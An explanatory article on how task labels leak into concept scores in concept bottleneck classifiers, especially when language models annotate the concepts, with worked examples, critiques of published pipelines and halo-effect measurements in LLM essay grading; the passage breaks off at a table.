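# Task-label leakage in concept scores produced by language models

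## What does it mean for a task label to leak into a concept score?

A concept bottleneck is a classifier that first scores an input on named concepts, such as the quality of the food and the service in a restaurant review. It then predicts a label, such as whether the review is positive, from those scores alone. Label leakage occurs when a concept score contains information about the label that the concept's true value does not. A classifier with leaking scores can be accurate, but a reader who takes the scores as facts about food and service will misunderstand why. Researchers described the problem in image classifiers in 2021. It has since become relevant to text, where large language models often assign the concept scores.

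### The concept bottleneck and what it promises

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design, although similar classifiers for faces and animals date from 2009. The classifier has the form f(g(x)), where g maps an input x, say a knee x-ray, to scores for k concepts such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. Then f maps those scores to the label, here the severity of arthritis, so the input can affect the prediction only through the scores.

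There are three ways to train g and f. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the label from the concepts' true values. In sequential training, g is trained first, and f then learns to predict the label from g's scores. Joint training fits both at once, minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. When λ is small, training barely penalises concept error, so a score can drift away from its concept if that improves the label prediction.

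Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays labeled with ten clinical concepts and on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species labeled with 112 attributes. The joint bottleneck did slightly better than an ordinary neural network on the x-rays and slightly worse on the birds, where it misidentified the species in 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

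The design is attractive because a radiologist can inspect the scores and see which findings led to a grade of severe arthritis. She can also intervene. If the model has scored an artefact as a bone spur, she corrects the score and f gives a new prediction. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose substantially. They cautioned that interventions make sense only as far as the scores align with the true concepts, and proposed checking this by measuring concept accuracy on held-out data. That check turned out to be too weak. According to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), even accurate concepts can carry information that helps predict the label but isn't part of the concept's meaning. This information is hard to notice because it doesn't harm performance.

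### The language-model version

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline for text that is a good example of how the parts fit together. The pipeline starts with an empty list of concepts and prompts GPT-4 to propose some. Suppose the list has grown to "atmosphere" and "food quality". Two reviews that praise both will get the same scores, even if one gave three stars because the menu was short and the other gave five. The pipeline shows GPT-4 such misclassified texts, and GPT-4 might propose "menu variety" to tell them apart. Each concept comes with a description, a question, a set of permitted answers and criteria for choosing among them. The pipeline keeps a new concept only if it improves the classifier by more than a threshold on a sample of the training texts.

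GPT-4 then acts as the annotator, the model that assigns the concept scores. For each text and concept, it answers the question without worked examples and quotes a supporting snippet. For menu variety, the possible answers are "wide variety" (scored +1), "low variety" (−1), "uncertain" (0) and "not applicable" (0). The last step fits a linear or logistic regression to the scores. The regression weights show how much each concept counts across the dataset, and the scores and snippets explain individual cases.

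This classifier averaged 89.6% accuracy on three sentiment datasets, compared with 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Crowd workers answered the same concept questions, and their answers exactly matched GPT-4's 82.4% of the time on average for restaurant reviews. Agreement was 57.1% for fake news, partly because GPT-4 judged concepts such as "fact checking" without any outside source to check against.

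Later systems leave the scoring step largely unchanged. *REC-CBM* (2026), a bottleneck for grading students' answers, instructs a language model to score each rubric concept independently and attach a short piece of evidence. Other designs, which *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) reviews, build the concept layer into the language model and train it. Findings about leakage in trained image models apply more directly to these designs than to a pipeline that only prompts a language model.

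### Two definitions

Let C be the true value of a concept for a text, S the score that the annotator gives and Y the task label. Both common definitions of leakage use mutual information. The mutual information I(S;Y) is how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about Y on average, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. If half the reviews are positive, I(S;Y) is 0 bits when the score is unrelated to the label and 1 bit when the score always determines the label.

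The marginal form of the definition compares the score with the concept. Leakage is present when

I(S;Y) > I(C;Y),

that is, when the score predicts the label better than the true concept does. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states task leakage this way. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn the difference between the two sides into a measure, which they divide by the uncertainty of the label and set to zero whenever it is negative.

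The conditional form holds the true concept fixed. Leakage is present when

I(S;Y | C) > 0,

so that a person who already knows the true value of the concept would still learn something about the label from the score. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage in this form for trained bottlenecks, with the predicted probabilities as S and the yes-or-no concept values as C.

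The excess in the marginal form is never larger than the conditional quantity, because the score and the true concept together carry I(C;Y) + I(S;Y | C) bits about the label, and the score alone cannot carry more than the pair. So whenever the marginal form detects leakage, the conditional form does too, but the conditional form can also detect leakage that the marginal form misses.

### An invented example

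Suppose that half of a set of reviews are positive and that each concept is present in a review with 50% probability, independent of the label and the other concepts. Perfect concept scores would then predict the label correctly 50% of the time, however many concepts there were. Now suppose an annotator answers yes or no for each concept. It answers correctly on the 60% of reviews where the evidence for that concept is clear. On the other 40%, it answers yes exactly when the review is positive. Whether a review is clear about one concept is independent of whether it is clear about another.

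Each score agrees with the truth on 80% of the texts, which includes all of the clear ones and, by chance, half of the unclear ones. It matches the label on 70%, which includes half of the clear texts and all of the unclear ones. A majority vote over five such scores predicts the label with 83.7% accuracy, and a vote over eleven reaches 92.2%, even though the true concepts don't help predict the label. The improvement from voting depends on the independence assumption. If the same texts were unclear for every concept, the vote would stay at 70% no matter how many concepts it counted.

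I(C;Y) is 0 bits and I(S;Y) is about 0.12 bits, so the marginal form shows leakage. The conditional quantity I(S;Y | C) is larger, about 0.24 bits, because someone who knows the true concept value can tell when the score differs from it. The score differs in 20% of cases, all of them unclear texts, where the score equals the label. In the other 80%, the score matches the label 62.5% of the time.

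An evaluator who compared these scores with human answers would find 80% agreement, about what Ludan and colleagues report for GPT-4 on restaurant reviews, though their figure is not evidence that GPT-4 leaked the label. An annotator that made the same number of mistakes at random would also show 80% agreement, but its scores would predict the label with 50% accuracy. An intervention that replaced all five scores with their correct values would expose the difference, because accuracy with the leaked scores would fall from 83.7% to 50%.

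The scores in the example leak even though they are yes-or-no answers. This seems to conflict with a claim by Parisini and colleagues that hard bottlenecks cannot leak "by definition", but their claim concerns a bottleneck in which g and f both learn from true concept values, and g learns without reference to the label. Because f is not trained on g's outputs, it cannot learn a pattern in g's mistakes. A language-model pipeline usually has no true values to learn from, so it fits f to the annotator's own scores. If the annotator's mistakes are biased towards the label, f will learn to use them.

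### How noise hides leakage

Real concepts correlate with labels, and real annotators also make mistakes unrelated to the label. The marginal form can then miss leakage. Suppose a second invented annotator scores a concept whose true value matches the label 80% of the time, so that I(C;Y) is about 0.28 bits. The annotator is right on 40% of texts, copies the label on 30% and answers at random on the rest. Its score matches the label 77% of the time, and I(S;Y) is about 0.22 bits, which is less than I(C;Y) because the random answers remove more of the legitimate information than the copying adds. The marginal form therefore reports no leakage, even though the annotator copies the label on nearly a third of the texts. The measure of Parisini and colleagues would return zero, and they interpret a negative difference as poor concept learning.

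The conditional quantity is still positive here, at about 0.055 bits. Random answers make it smaller but cannot cancel it, because there is no legitimate information left to subtract once C is fixed. They also cannot produce it, because if the annotator's errors depend only on chance, S adds nothing about Y once C is known.

The conditional form requires the score, the true concept and the label for the same texts, and it is hard to estimate. It also depends on how finely the true concept was recorded. If human annotators marked food quality only as good or bad, a score from 0 to 1 that accurately tracks how good the food was would carry extra information about the star rating, and the conditional form would count this as leakage. A score can also carry information about other concepts, which Parisini and colleagues measure separately as interconcept leakage. Conditioning on all the true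 concepts, instead of only the one that the score names, removes that part of the leakage.

### Error, missing concepts and true correlation

Ordinary annotation error makes concept scores less useful, so accuracy should fall. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), ChatGPT supplied the bird attributes for the CUB image classification dataset, and its annotations agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time. A bottleneck trained on them reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 74.3% for one trained on the human annotations. The drop is surprisingly small for so much disagreement, probably because ChatGPT described each species once instead of looking at individual photographs. Its mistakes would then be the same for every bird of a species, so they would correlate with the label and could still help to tell species apart.

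An incomplete concept set is one whose true values do not fully determine the label. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a local biopsy. The treatment depends heavily on whether the cancer has spread, which no local concept records. Incompleteness is a property of the concepts and would exist even if the scores were perfect. It makes leakage possible, because if the true concepts together determined the label, no score could add information about it, and I(S;Y | C), with C standing for the whole set, would be zero.

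*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this leakage in a synthetic dataset. The label is positive when at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts hold, but the bottleneck includes only two of the three. Those two determine the label when they agree, and otherwise the label is equally likely to be positive or negative, so their true values allow at most 75% accuracy. A jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90% for every λ of 0.1 or less because its scores for the two included concepts also contained information about the missing one.

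A bottleneck works only if its concepts truly correlate with the label, but the correlation need not be causal. Koh and colleagues imagine swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. The swelling is still a fair basis for prediction, and correcting a wrong swelling score can still improve the result. People who write positive reviews usually did like the food, so even a perfect annotator's food-quality scores will predict the rating. Leakage is only the correlation between score and label that exceeds the true correlation between concept and label.

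"Leaky" has a second meaning in the text literature that can confuse readers. Ludan and colleagues call a concept leaky when it performs the task itself, such as "overall opinion of the restaurant", and they judged 15% of GPT-4's concepts to be leaky. The true value of such a concept is already close to the label, so it explains the label poorly, but its scores may be entirely faithful.

### Leakage in trained image models

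The first studies concerned neural networks that learn their concept scores, particularly soft scores, which are probabilities or other numbers instead of categories. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reduced the knee x-ray bottleneck to one concept at a time and compared it with an "oracle" that received the true value of the same concept. Across the ten concepts, the oracle's error in predicting the arthritis grade ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The jointly trained bottleneck's error ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as its error of 0.42 with all ten concepts. A single score could therefore carry most of the information the network was able to extract about the grade, whichever concept it was named after. Sequential and independent training gave errors close to the oracle's, so joint training appeared to be the cause of the leakage.

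Mahinpei and colleagues found that sequential training also causes leakage. They used images of handwritten digits, trained g to recognise fours and fives, and removed every four and five from the data. Both concepts were then false for every image, so a classifier using only the two scores to tell odd digits from even ones should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time. This happens because a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", and this distance differs systematically between, say, ones and eights. The score therefore preserves some of the structure of the data, which f can use to predict the label.

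*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates leakage using points in a plane. The points form four clusters, one for each combination of concept and label, so knowing the concept does not help predict the label. Soft concept scores nevertheless predicted the label with about 86% accuracy. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 50%. Other work from 2022 explored remedies, including a side channel for the missing information and a rule for rejecting inputs prone to leakage.

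### What changes with a language-model annotator

In the usual text pipeline, f learns from the task labels but the annotator does not, so training cannot push label information into the scores as it can in joint training. Categorical answers also remove most of the fine numerical detail that f used in the digit experiment. If the label still affects the scores, it must reach the annotator through the prompt, the text or the model's prior knowledge.

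The simplest case is leakage through the prompt, which may state the label or name the task. Leakage through the text is harder to deal with. A review that never mentions the service may still make it obvious that the customer was happy, and a model asked about the service can answer from that general impression.

There is evidence from text annotation outside bottlenecks that a model's own knowledge can affect its answers. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) considers language models that annotate texts about well-known people. If a text gives no hint of someone's occupation, the correct answer is that one cannot determine it, so a model that recognises the name and answers "actor" is wrong even if the person is an actor. To isolate the effect of recognition, the study puts control names, some of them made up, into the same text. When a text contradicted what the models knew about a person,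 none of the three models ever gave the remembered answer, though they recognised 93–99% of the names. The study concerns facts about people, not task labels, so it supports this route only by analogy. It suggests that outside knowledge matters mainly where the text offers no evidence, which is also where the annotator in the coin-flip example goes wrong.

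## When does the pipeline itself put the label into the scores?

Concept scores can leak the label even if the annotator never guesses it, because the pipeline itself can add it. Some pipelines use the known label to alter the scores after the annotator produces them. Others show labeled texts to the model that writes the concepts, which may then reword the label as a concept.

### Correcting scores with the gold label

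The clearest case is automatic concept correction, a step that Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues use to train a text classifier in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). They first ask ChatGPT for concepts, one class at a time. For Yelp reviews, they ask for 100 features "often present in a negative Yelp review" and, in a separate prompt, 100 features of positive reviews. The negative concepts include "overpriced", and the positive ones include "amazing flavors".

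The annotator in this system is a sentence-embedding model, which converts a text into a vector. The score S_i(x) of text x on concept c_i is the dot product of the text's vector and the vector for the concept's name, so it measures how similar the two are. Sun and colleagues chose this method to avoid the many calls needed to score concepts with a language model. DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, has 560,000 training texts, and asking a language model about 476 concepts for each would take about 267 million calls.

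The correction comes next. Let y be the text's gold label, meaning the label recorded in the dataset, and let M(c_i) be the class for which ChatGPT generated concept c_i. The corrected score is

S_i^ACC(x) = S_i(x) if S_i(x) > 0 and M(c_i) = y, and 0 otherwise.

The correction step removes negative scores and sets a concept's score to zero whenever the concept came from a different class than the text. Sun and colleagues give the example of a review that praises the lobster tails but complains about the price. The correction would erase such a review's score for "amazing flavors" if its training label were negative, or its score for "overpriced" if the label were positive, even though the text would be the same.

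A neural network then learns to reproduce the corrected scores from the text, and a linear layer learns to predict the class from the network's scores. The system doesn't use the gold label when it scores a new text, so the reported test accuracy is a fair measure of how well it classifies. With RoBERTa as the underlying network, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.1% on film reviews, from 93.1% to 98.1% on Yelp, from 90.1% to 94.5% on news topics and from 98.3% to 99.3% on DBpedia. Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 3.5%. The correction brought the bottleneck's accuracy to within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa's on every dataset.

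### What the network learns from corrected scores

Suppose the network minimises squared error. Its best prediction for a text is then the average of the target over all the labels that the text might have. The embedding score S_i(x) depends only on the text, so the target is max(S_i(x), 0) if the label is M(c_i) and zero if it is not. The average is

max(S_i(x), 0) × P(y = M(c_i) | x).

The best predictor of the corrected score is therefore the original positive score multiplied by the probability of the class given the text. Suppose two reviews complain about prices in the same words and both have a similarity of 0.4 to "overpriced". If the rest of the first review makes it 90% likely to be negative, and the second praises everything else and is 10% likely to be negative, their learned scores are 0.36 and 0.04. A reader would wrongly conclude from these scores that the second customer hardly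 minded the prices.

The pipeline multiplies the score of every concept on the negative list by the same probability, so the linear layer can estimate that probability well by adding up the scores. In effect, the network has to learn to classify the text before it can score the concepts.

The formula is not exact for Sun and colleagues' system, because they train with a cubed form of cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two score vectors. But the effect does not depend on squared error, since the best output under ordinary cosine similarity also weights each class's concepts by the probability of that class.

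They defend the step by arguing that embedding scores may not match human reasoning and that the correction makes them more accurate. They point to the higher classification accuracy, but leakage would also raise it. They also had crowd workers rate how well the five highest-scoring texts for a concept fit it. The corrected system averaged 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a baseline in which Llama 3 answered the concept questions. These ratings don't isolate the effect of the correction because the workers did not rate the uncorrected system. Checking only the five highest-scoring texts is also a poor way to find this problem, because the product of similarity and class probability is largest where both are high, so these texts will usually contain the concept. The errors are in texts such as the favourable review that mentions high prices.

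Another of their experiments suggests that the scores retain some of the concept's meaning. When they removed "overpriced" from the trained classifier, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews described something as overpriced. The formula predicts this, since similarity to the concept is still one of its two factors.

Some of the system's explanations are harder to defend. For a complaint about a haircut that had gone up from $25 to $32, the five most important concepts were all negative. They included "excessive fees", which is reasonable, but also "excessive ads" and "no valet service". Scores driven by the class label would produce this pattern, although a crude similarity measure might also produce some of it.

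### Class-conditioned annotation

Automatic concept correction is one form of class-conditioned annotation, which uses an input's known class to decide which concepts the input may be marked as having. This puts the label into the scores even if they are only yes-or-no marks and the annotator makes no mistakes.

Suppose that half of a set of reviews are negative, and a designer lists ten concepts for the negative class. Each concept is true of 30% of reviews, independent of the label and of the other concepts, so a classifier that used the true values would be right 50% of the time. The annotator identifies every concept correctly. The designer then deletes all the marks from positive reviews, because the concepts belong to the negative class.

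After this, positive reviews have no marks, and a negative review has at least one with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97.2%. The rule "negative if there is any mark" is therefore right on 98.6% of the reviews. Since a single mark identifies the class with certainty, each concept is now nearly equivalent to the class label. This result should not depend on what the concepts mean, and researchers have tested that prediction by using random words as concepts.

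The marks would still look good to an evaluator. Each concept's marks agree with the truth on 85% of reviews, and every marked review has the concept, so a person who checked only marked reviews would find no errors. Under the conditional definition, the leakage is 0.3 bits per concept, because each concept is true in 30% of reviews, and in those reviews whether the concept is marked completely reveals the label.

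The 98.6% figure applies only where the designer knows the labels. For a new review, a trained model has to predict the marks, which it can do only as well as it can predict the class. Such a bottleneck should therefore be about as accurate as an ordinary classifier trained on the same texts, even if the concepts themselves reveal little. Sun and colleagues' results fit this prediction, though good concepts could also have produced them.

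Describing each class once has a similar effect, because the scores in the training data then depend only on the label. ChatGPT probably described the bird species this way in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*.

### What the annotator sees in published prompts

Pipelines that use a language model as the annotator could leak in a simpler way, by including the label or the task in the prompt. The published prompts of four text pipelines mostly include neither.

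The comparison includes the pipeline of Ludan and colleagues and three other systems, two of them medical. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) searches for a small set of concepts in clinical notes that predict an outcome, such as whether a patient will return to hospital. *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) uses yes-or-no questions, some written by a radiologist, about patient records. *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* (Balek, Sýkora and colleagues, 2024) predicts outcomes such as the quality grade of a research article from features of its abstract.

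| Annotation prompt | Task | Class names | Gold label | Labeled examples | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ludan and colleagues | Not named | No | No | Four product reviews with answers for "build quality", but no task labels | None being scored; one concept per prompt |
| Feng and colleagues | Not named | No | No | None | Five questions in one prompt |
| McInerney and colleagues | Not named in the questions | Some questions paraphrase a class | No | None | None; one question per prompt |
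| Balek and colleagues, prompt for "rigor" | Not named | No | No | None | None; one feature per prompt |

Ludan and colleagues include a worked example in their prompt that addresses general impressions directly. One of its four reviews contains the complaint "very disappointing" but doesn't mention how well the product was made. The sample answer for build quality is "uncertain", because an overall judgment is irrelevant. They also instruct GPT-4 in the prompt to ignore irrelevant information and avoid guessing.

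Feng and colleagues ask about a patient's social support, blood pressure, breathing, substance abuse and insurance in a single prompt. This saves calls, but the model answers each question with all five in its context, along with any answers it has already written. The questions also hint at the outcome the designer wants to predict, even though the prompt never names it.

REC-CBM, the concept bottleneck model for grading students' answers, names the grading task in its prompt and requests all the concept scores in one call. The language model is told to score each concept independently, but if it has just given low scores for two parts of an answer, those scores are in its context when it scores the third.

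Language models have also supplied concept annotations for training smaller networks. According to Sun and colleagues, Tan and colleagues (2023) used both human-annotated concepts and concepts that ChatGPT generated and labeled to train bottlenecks based on BERT and GPT-2. If ChatGPT's concept labels leak the task label, the smaller network learns to reproduce the leak, much as Sun and colleagues' network learns to reproduce the corrected scores.

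### Label information in the wording of a concept

In three of these systems, a language model also writes the concepts, and it is usually given much more information than the annotator.

Ludan and colleagues' pipeline prompts GPT-4 to propose concepts by giving it the dataset's name and description, an explanation of the labels and a set of texts with their gold labels. GPT-4 uses this information to write each concept's question and the criteria for answering it, and the pipeline copies most of that text into the annotation prompt. The annotator therefore reads instructions written by a model that has seen gold labels, although it never sees the label itself.

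The concepts already accepted for the fake-news dataset included "misleading information", "misleading language", "non-credible sources" and "unverified sources". An annotator asked whether an article contains "statements that are false or misleading" can infer that the task is fake-news detection without being told.

Balek and colleagues' automated workflow has the same structure. GPT-4o receives the dataset's name, the target variable's name and definition, and 40 randomly chosen rows. It then proposes the features and writes the prompts that a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, uses to extract their values. The "rigor" prompt in the table comes from their other workflow, in which people chose the features and wrote the prompts.

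Feng and colleagues reveal less about the target to the model that writes the concepts. Their example prompt refers to it only as "some outcome Y", but includes a ranked list of phrases that help predict what the existing concepts do not, so it still reveals which topics go with the outcome. In their bird experiment, they also did not tell the model that it was looking for differences between species.

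This evidence shows that removing the label and the task from the annotation prompt doesn't remove every trace of them, but it doesn't prove that the remaining traces change an annotator's answers.

### Concepts that restate the label

A model that designs concepts to separate the classes can do so easily by proposing the classes themselves. For sentiment, it might suggest "expresses satisfaction". Ludan and colleagues call such concepts leaky, though the concepts' scores may be faithful. A person who corrects one of these scores is in effect entering the label.

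The instructions encourage concepts that restate the label. Ludan and colleagues' proposal prompt includes the sentence "Good concepts are those that separate texts with one label from another." The pipeline keeps a concept only if it improves prediction, and no concept can carry more information about the label than the label itself, so the label is the best concept the search could find.

Their results show the effect of this incentive. In five runs on the same restaurant reviews, the mean squared errors in predicting the star rating were 0.43, 0.48, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.48. The two runs with the lowest errors, 0.29 and 0.36, both included concepts that restated the task, such as "dining experience" and "overall restaurant quality". Five runs are too few to measure the size of the effect.

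The same selection rule can also favour leakage in the strict sense, because it tests concepts using the annotator's scores rather than their true values. Suppose two concepts are equally informative, but the annotator's mistakes on one of them lean towards the label. That concept will appear more useful, so the pipeline will be more likely to keep it. Feng and colleagues use data that the proposing model has not seen to decide whether to accept a concept. This protects against concepts that fit a sample by chance, but it would not remove the bias, since the annotator would make the same kind of mistake on the new data.

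Asking for concepts one class at a time produces another kind of leakage, in which the concept's wording includes the class. For DBpedia, Sun and colleagues' prompts give "the artist's born date" as an example concept for artists and "the athlete's or sports stars' born date" for athletes. A date of birth doesn't indicate whether someone is an artist or an athlete, but deciding whether a text gives an *artist's* date of birth requires deciding whether the person is an artist. In their explanation for an entry on the composer Disma Fumagalli, "the artist's born date" was the most important concept. A reader might think the date helped the classifier, when the useful part of the concept was the word "artist's".

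Few of these papers include a filter for concepts that restate the label. Ludan and colleagues use a second prompt to improve each proposed concept. Its checklist covers overlapping answers, missing answers, leading questions, vague criteria, interference with other concepts and invalid responses, but not restating the label. One of the prompt's examples changes the permitted answers of a concept named "review sentiment" but keeps the concept. Ludan and colleagues leave the filtering of such concepts to future work, and the five steps of Sun and colleagues' method do not include a filter either.

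Feng and colleagues instruct the model to reject a proposed concept if it would agree or disagree with an existing one more than 95% of the time. This catches duplicates. A similar comparison with the label Y would catch concepts that restate it, but the model cannot make that comparison when the prompt doesn't identify Y.

McInerney and colleagues, who discuss the problem most directly, warn that "Is the patient at risk of death?" would paraphrase the task of predicting death in hospital. They recommend questions that correlate with the outcome but are distinct from it and easy to verify in the record. In their experiment on chest x-ray reports, they removed two of the outcomes, consolidation and pleural effusion, because the radiologist's questions included exact equivalents.

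Several of the 105 questions were still nearly equivalent to the outcomes being predicted. "Is this patient normal?" was a question for the outcome "no finding", and "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" was one for cardiomegaly (the medical term for an enlarged heart). For the outcome "enlarged cardiomediastinum", the radiologist listed only one relevant question, which asked about an enlarged cardiomediastinal silhouette, and the trained classifier ranked it first of all 105. McInerney and colleagues correctly count this as agreement between the classifier and the expert, but any classifier would probably find that question useful.

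Their models for hospital notes included the question "Is the condition life-threatening?" as a predictor of death. The answers were soft scores, based on the probability the language model gave to "yes". Replacing them with hard yes-or-no answers reduced the area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For predicting death, the area fell by 0.052 with diagnoses alone and by 0.088 when the model also had this question and one about chronic illness. One possible reason is that the probability of "yes" to the life-threatening question served as an estimate of the risk of death, which a hard answer would mostly discard. The experiment added both questions together, so it cannot separate their effects.

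## Can a language model infer the label and let it shape its concept answers?

A language model annotating concepts may be able to infer the label without seeing it. Anyone who reads an enthusiastic restaurant review can tell that the rating is high. Radiology reports can be even more direct. McInerney and colleagues looked through some of the chest x-ray reports in their experiment and found that the wording often gave the outcome outright. The concept questions can also hint at the task, as those of Feng and colleagues do. With reviews, the model will probably infer the label even without guessing the task, because the label is the writer's overall opinion.

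Inferring the label does no harm if the annotator answers each question from the relevant words in the text. But when the text leaves a question open, the annotator may answer based on what usually accompanies the label.

### How an inferred label fills a gap in the text

Take a review that praises the food and never mentions the decor. The annotator must still score the concept "the decor was good". Let c stand for that concept being true, x for the review and y for its label. Then

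P(c | x) = Σ_y P(c | x, y) × P(y | x).

The concept score is the average, over the possible labels, of the probability that the decor was good given the review and the label, with each label weighted by its probability given the review. This is the law of total probability, which any consistent set of beliefs satisfies. A language model's answers can follow roughly the same pattern even if the model doesn't perform the calculation.

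When a review describes the decor in detail, P(c | x, y) is about the same whether the review is positive or negative, so the probability of the label has almost no effect on the score. When a review doesn't mention the decor, P(c | x, y) is roughly P(c | y), which is how often the decor is good among reviews with that label.

Suppose the decor is good in 80% of the restaurants that get positive reviews and 40% of those that get negative ones. If a review doesn't mention the decor and the annotator is 95% sure that the review is positive, the decor score is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.78. Another review that omits the decor but complains about the food might have a 5% chance of being positive, and its score would be 0.42. In general, the score is 0.4 + 0.4p, where p is the annotator's probability that the review is positive. The decor score therefore depends only on the annotator's prediction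 of the rating, and f can recover p exactly.

Hard yes-or-no answers prevent this leak only sometimes. An annotator that rounds 0.78 to yes and 0.42 to no still reveals which review it took to be positive. If 60% of badly reviewed restaurants had good decor, the scores would be 0.79 and 0.61, and both would round to yes, which would remove the leak.

The fallback applies only to omitted concepts, whereas the automatic concept correction of Sun and colleagues ties every concept's score to the probability of the class, even when the text describes the concept clearly. The scores of all the omitted concepts depend on the same p, so ten of them give f no more information than one does, and they cannot predict the label better than the annotator could by itself.

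An experiment by McInerney and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on how much label inference could contribute to their concept bottleneck's accuracy. They asked their annotator, Flan-T5, to predict the outcomes directly. It did worse than the bottleneck on hospital readmission and chest x-ray reports, about as well on diagnostic categories, and slightly better on death in hospital. Label inference could therefore account for much of the bottleneck's accuracy in predicting death, but probably not all of its accuracy on readmission, unless Flan-T5 can infer more than its direct answers show.

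The fallback also requires concepts and labels to be correlated in real texts, and they are. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) mostly used ChatGPT to mark which reviews mention concepts such as food, music or style. For 10 of the 12 concepts in their four review datasets, a large share of the reviews that mentioned the concept were positive. Models learn these associations. When they trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews, a mention of music shifted its accuracy by about 12 percentage points in favour of positive reviews over negative ones. They tested whether models use a concept to guess the label, but did not test the reverse.

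### When the inference is correct

One might object that 0.78 is the right answer. If the assumed percentages are accurate and the annotator's confidence is justified, the decor was good in 78% of such cases. An annotator that ignored the tone of the review would estimate the decor less accurately, so it seems odd to call using the tone a fault.

Whether letting the inferred label shape an answer is a mistake depends on what the concept is about. "Does the writer praise the decor?" is a question about the text. If the review doesn't mention the decor, the correct answer is "not stated", and an annotator that answers yes is wrong even if the decor was good. Researchers who code events from documents follow this rule. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) treats "Not Available" as the correct entry for a casualty count that the source doesn't mention, and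 measures how often a model is right when it gives that answer.

The question "Was the decor good?" is about the restaurant, so inferring the answer can be legitimate. Many medical concepts are similar. A doctor wants to know whether the patient has kidney disease, not whether the note mentions it, and will often infer it from other findings.

But even a correct inference makes the score a poor explanation. Suppose half of the reviews are positive and none mentions the decor. The annotator always gives a review either a 95% or a 5% chance of being positive, and these probabilities are accurate. Someone could predict the label with 70% accuracy from the true state of the decor, but with 95% accuracy from the annotator's decor score. I(C;Y) is about 0.12 bits, I(S;Y) is about 0.71 and I(S;Y | C) is about 0.61, so the score leaks under both definitions even though the annotator has made no mistake.

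The classifier f puts heavy weight on decor but has learned nothing about it. The annotator scored the decor highly because it inferred that the review was positive, and f then predicted a positive review from that high score. A restaurant owner who saw the weight might be misled into redecorating. An intervention on the decor score would also make the prediction worse. If someone visited the restaurant, found it ugly and corrected the score, f would become less confident that the review was positive, even though the review's wording left little doubt.

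The answer format can determine which kind of question the annotator answers. Ludan and colleagues allow the answers "uncertain" and "not applicable". McInerney and colleagues divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so even a note that never mentions a condition gets a number for it. They acknowledge that it is usually hard to verify whether such a number measures the feature named in the question.

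Correct inference leaks the label only through concepts that really correlate with the label, which helps to distinguish it from error. If good decor were equally common among positive and negative reviews, the fallback score would be the same for both. A test that keeps only irrelevant concepts would therefore miss this kind of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* traces that approach to earlier work. The paper's own measure starts with the concepts least correlated with the label but then adds the others one by one, so it could detect this leakage.

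If an annotator's score varies with the label even for an unrelated concept, correct inference cannot be the reason. Psychologists would suspect a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences ratings of separate attributes.

### Halo effects in language models that grade essays

The most detailed measurements come from essay grading. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) reports an audit of 12 language models from four providers. All 12 graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 11 also graded 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection from a 2012 competition. Each model graded each essay three times. For the Portuguese essays, it scored five competencies in a single response, too short for it to reason first. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data, although no outside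 registry confirms the date.

A model's scores for the five competencies will correlate even without a halo, because good writers tend to do well on all of them. The raw correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. To remove the part that reflects ability, Sunkavalli fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for separating the quality of an essay from the severity of its rater. For essay n, rater j, competency d and repetition r, the log-odds of score category k over the category below it are

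θ_n − α_j − δ_d − ρ_r − τ_k.

Here θ_n is the quality of the essay, α_j the severity of the rater, δ_d the difficulty of the competency, ρ_r an adjustment for the repetition and τ_k the difficulty of the step to category k. The residual is the rater's score minus the score the fitted model predicts. Residual halo is the correlation between two competencies' residuals, averaged over all pairs of competencies. It is positive when, for example, a rater who is unexpectedly generous about an essay's grammar also tends to be unexpectedly generous about its argument.

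The mean residual halo across the 12 models was r = 0.264, and individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli's two comparisons with people lead to different conclusions about whether this is high.

| Comparison | Language models | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
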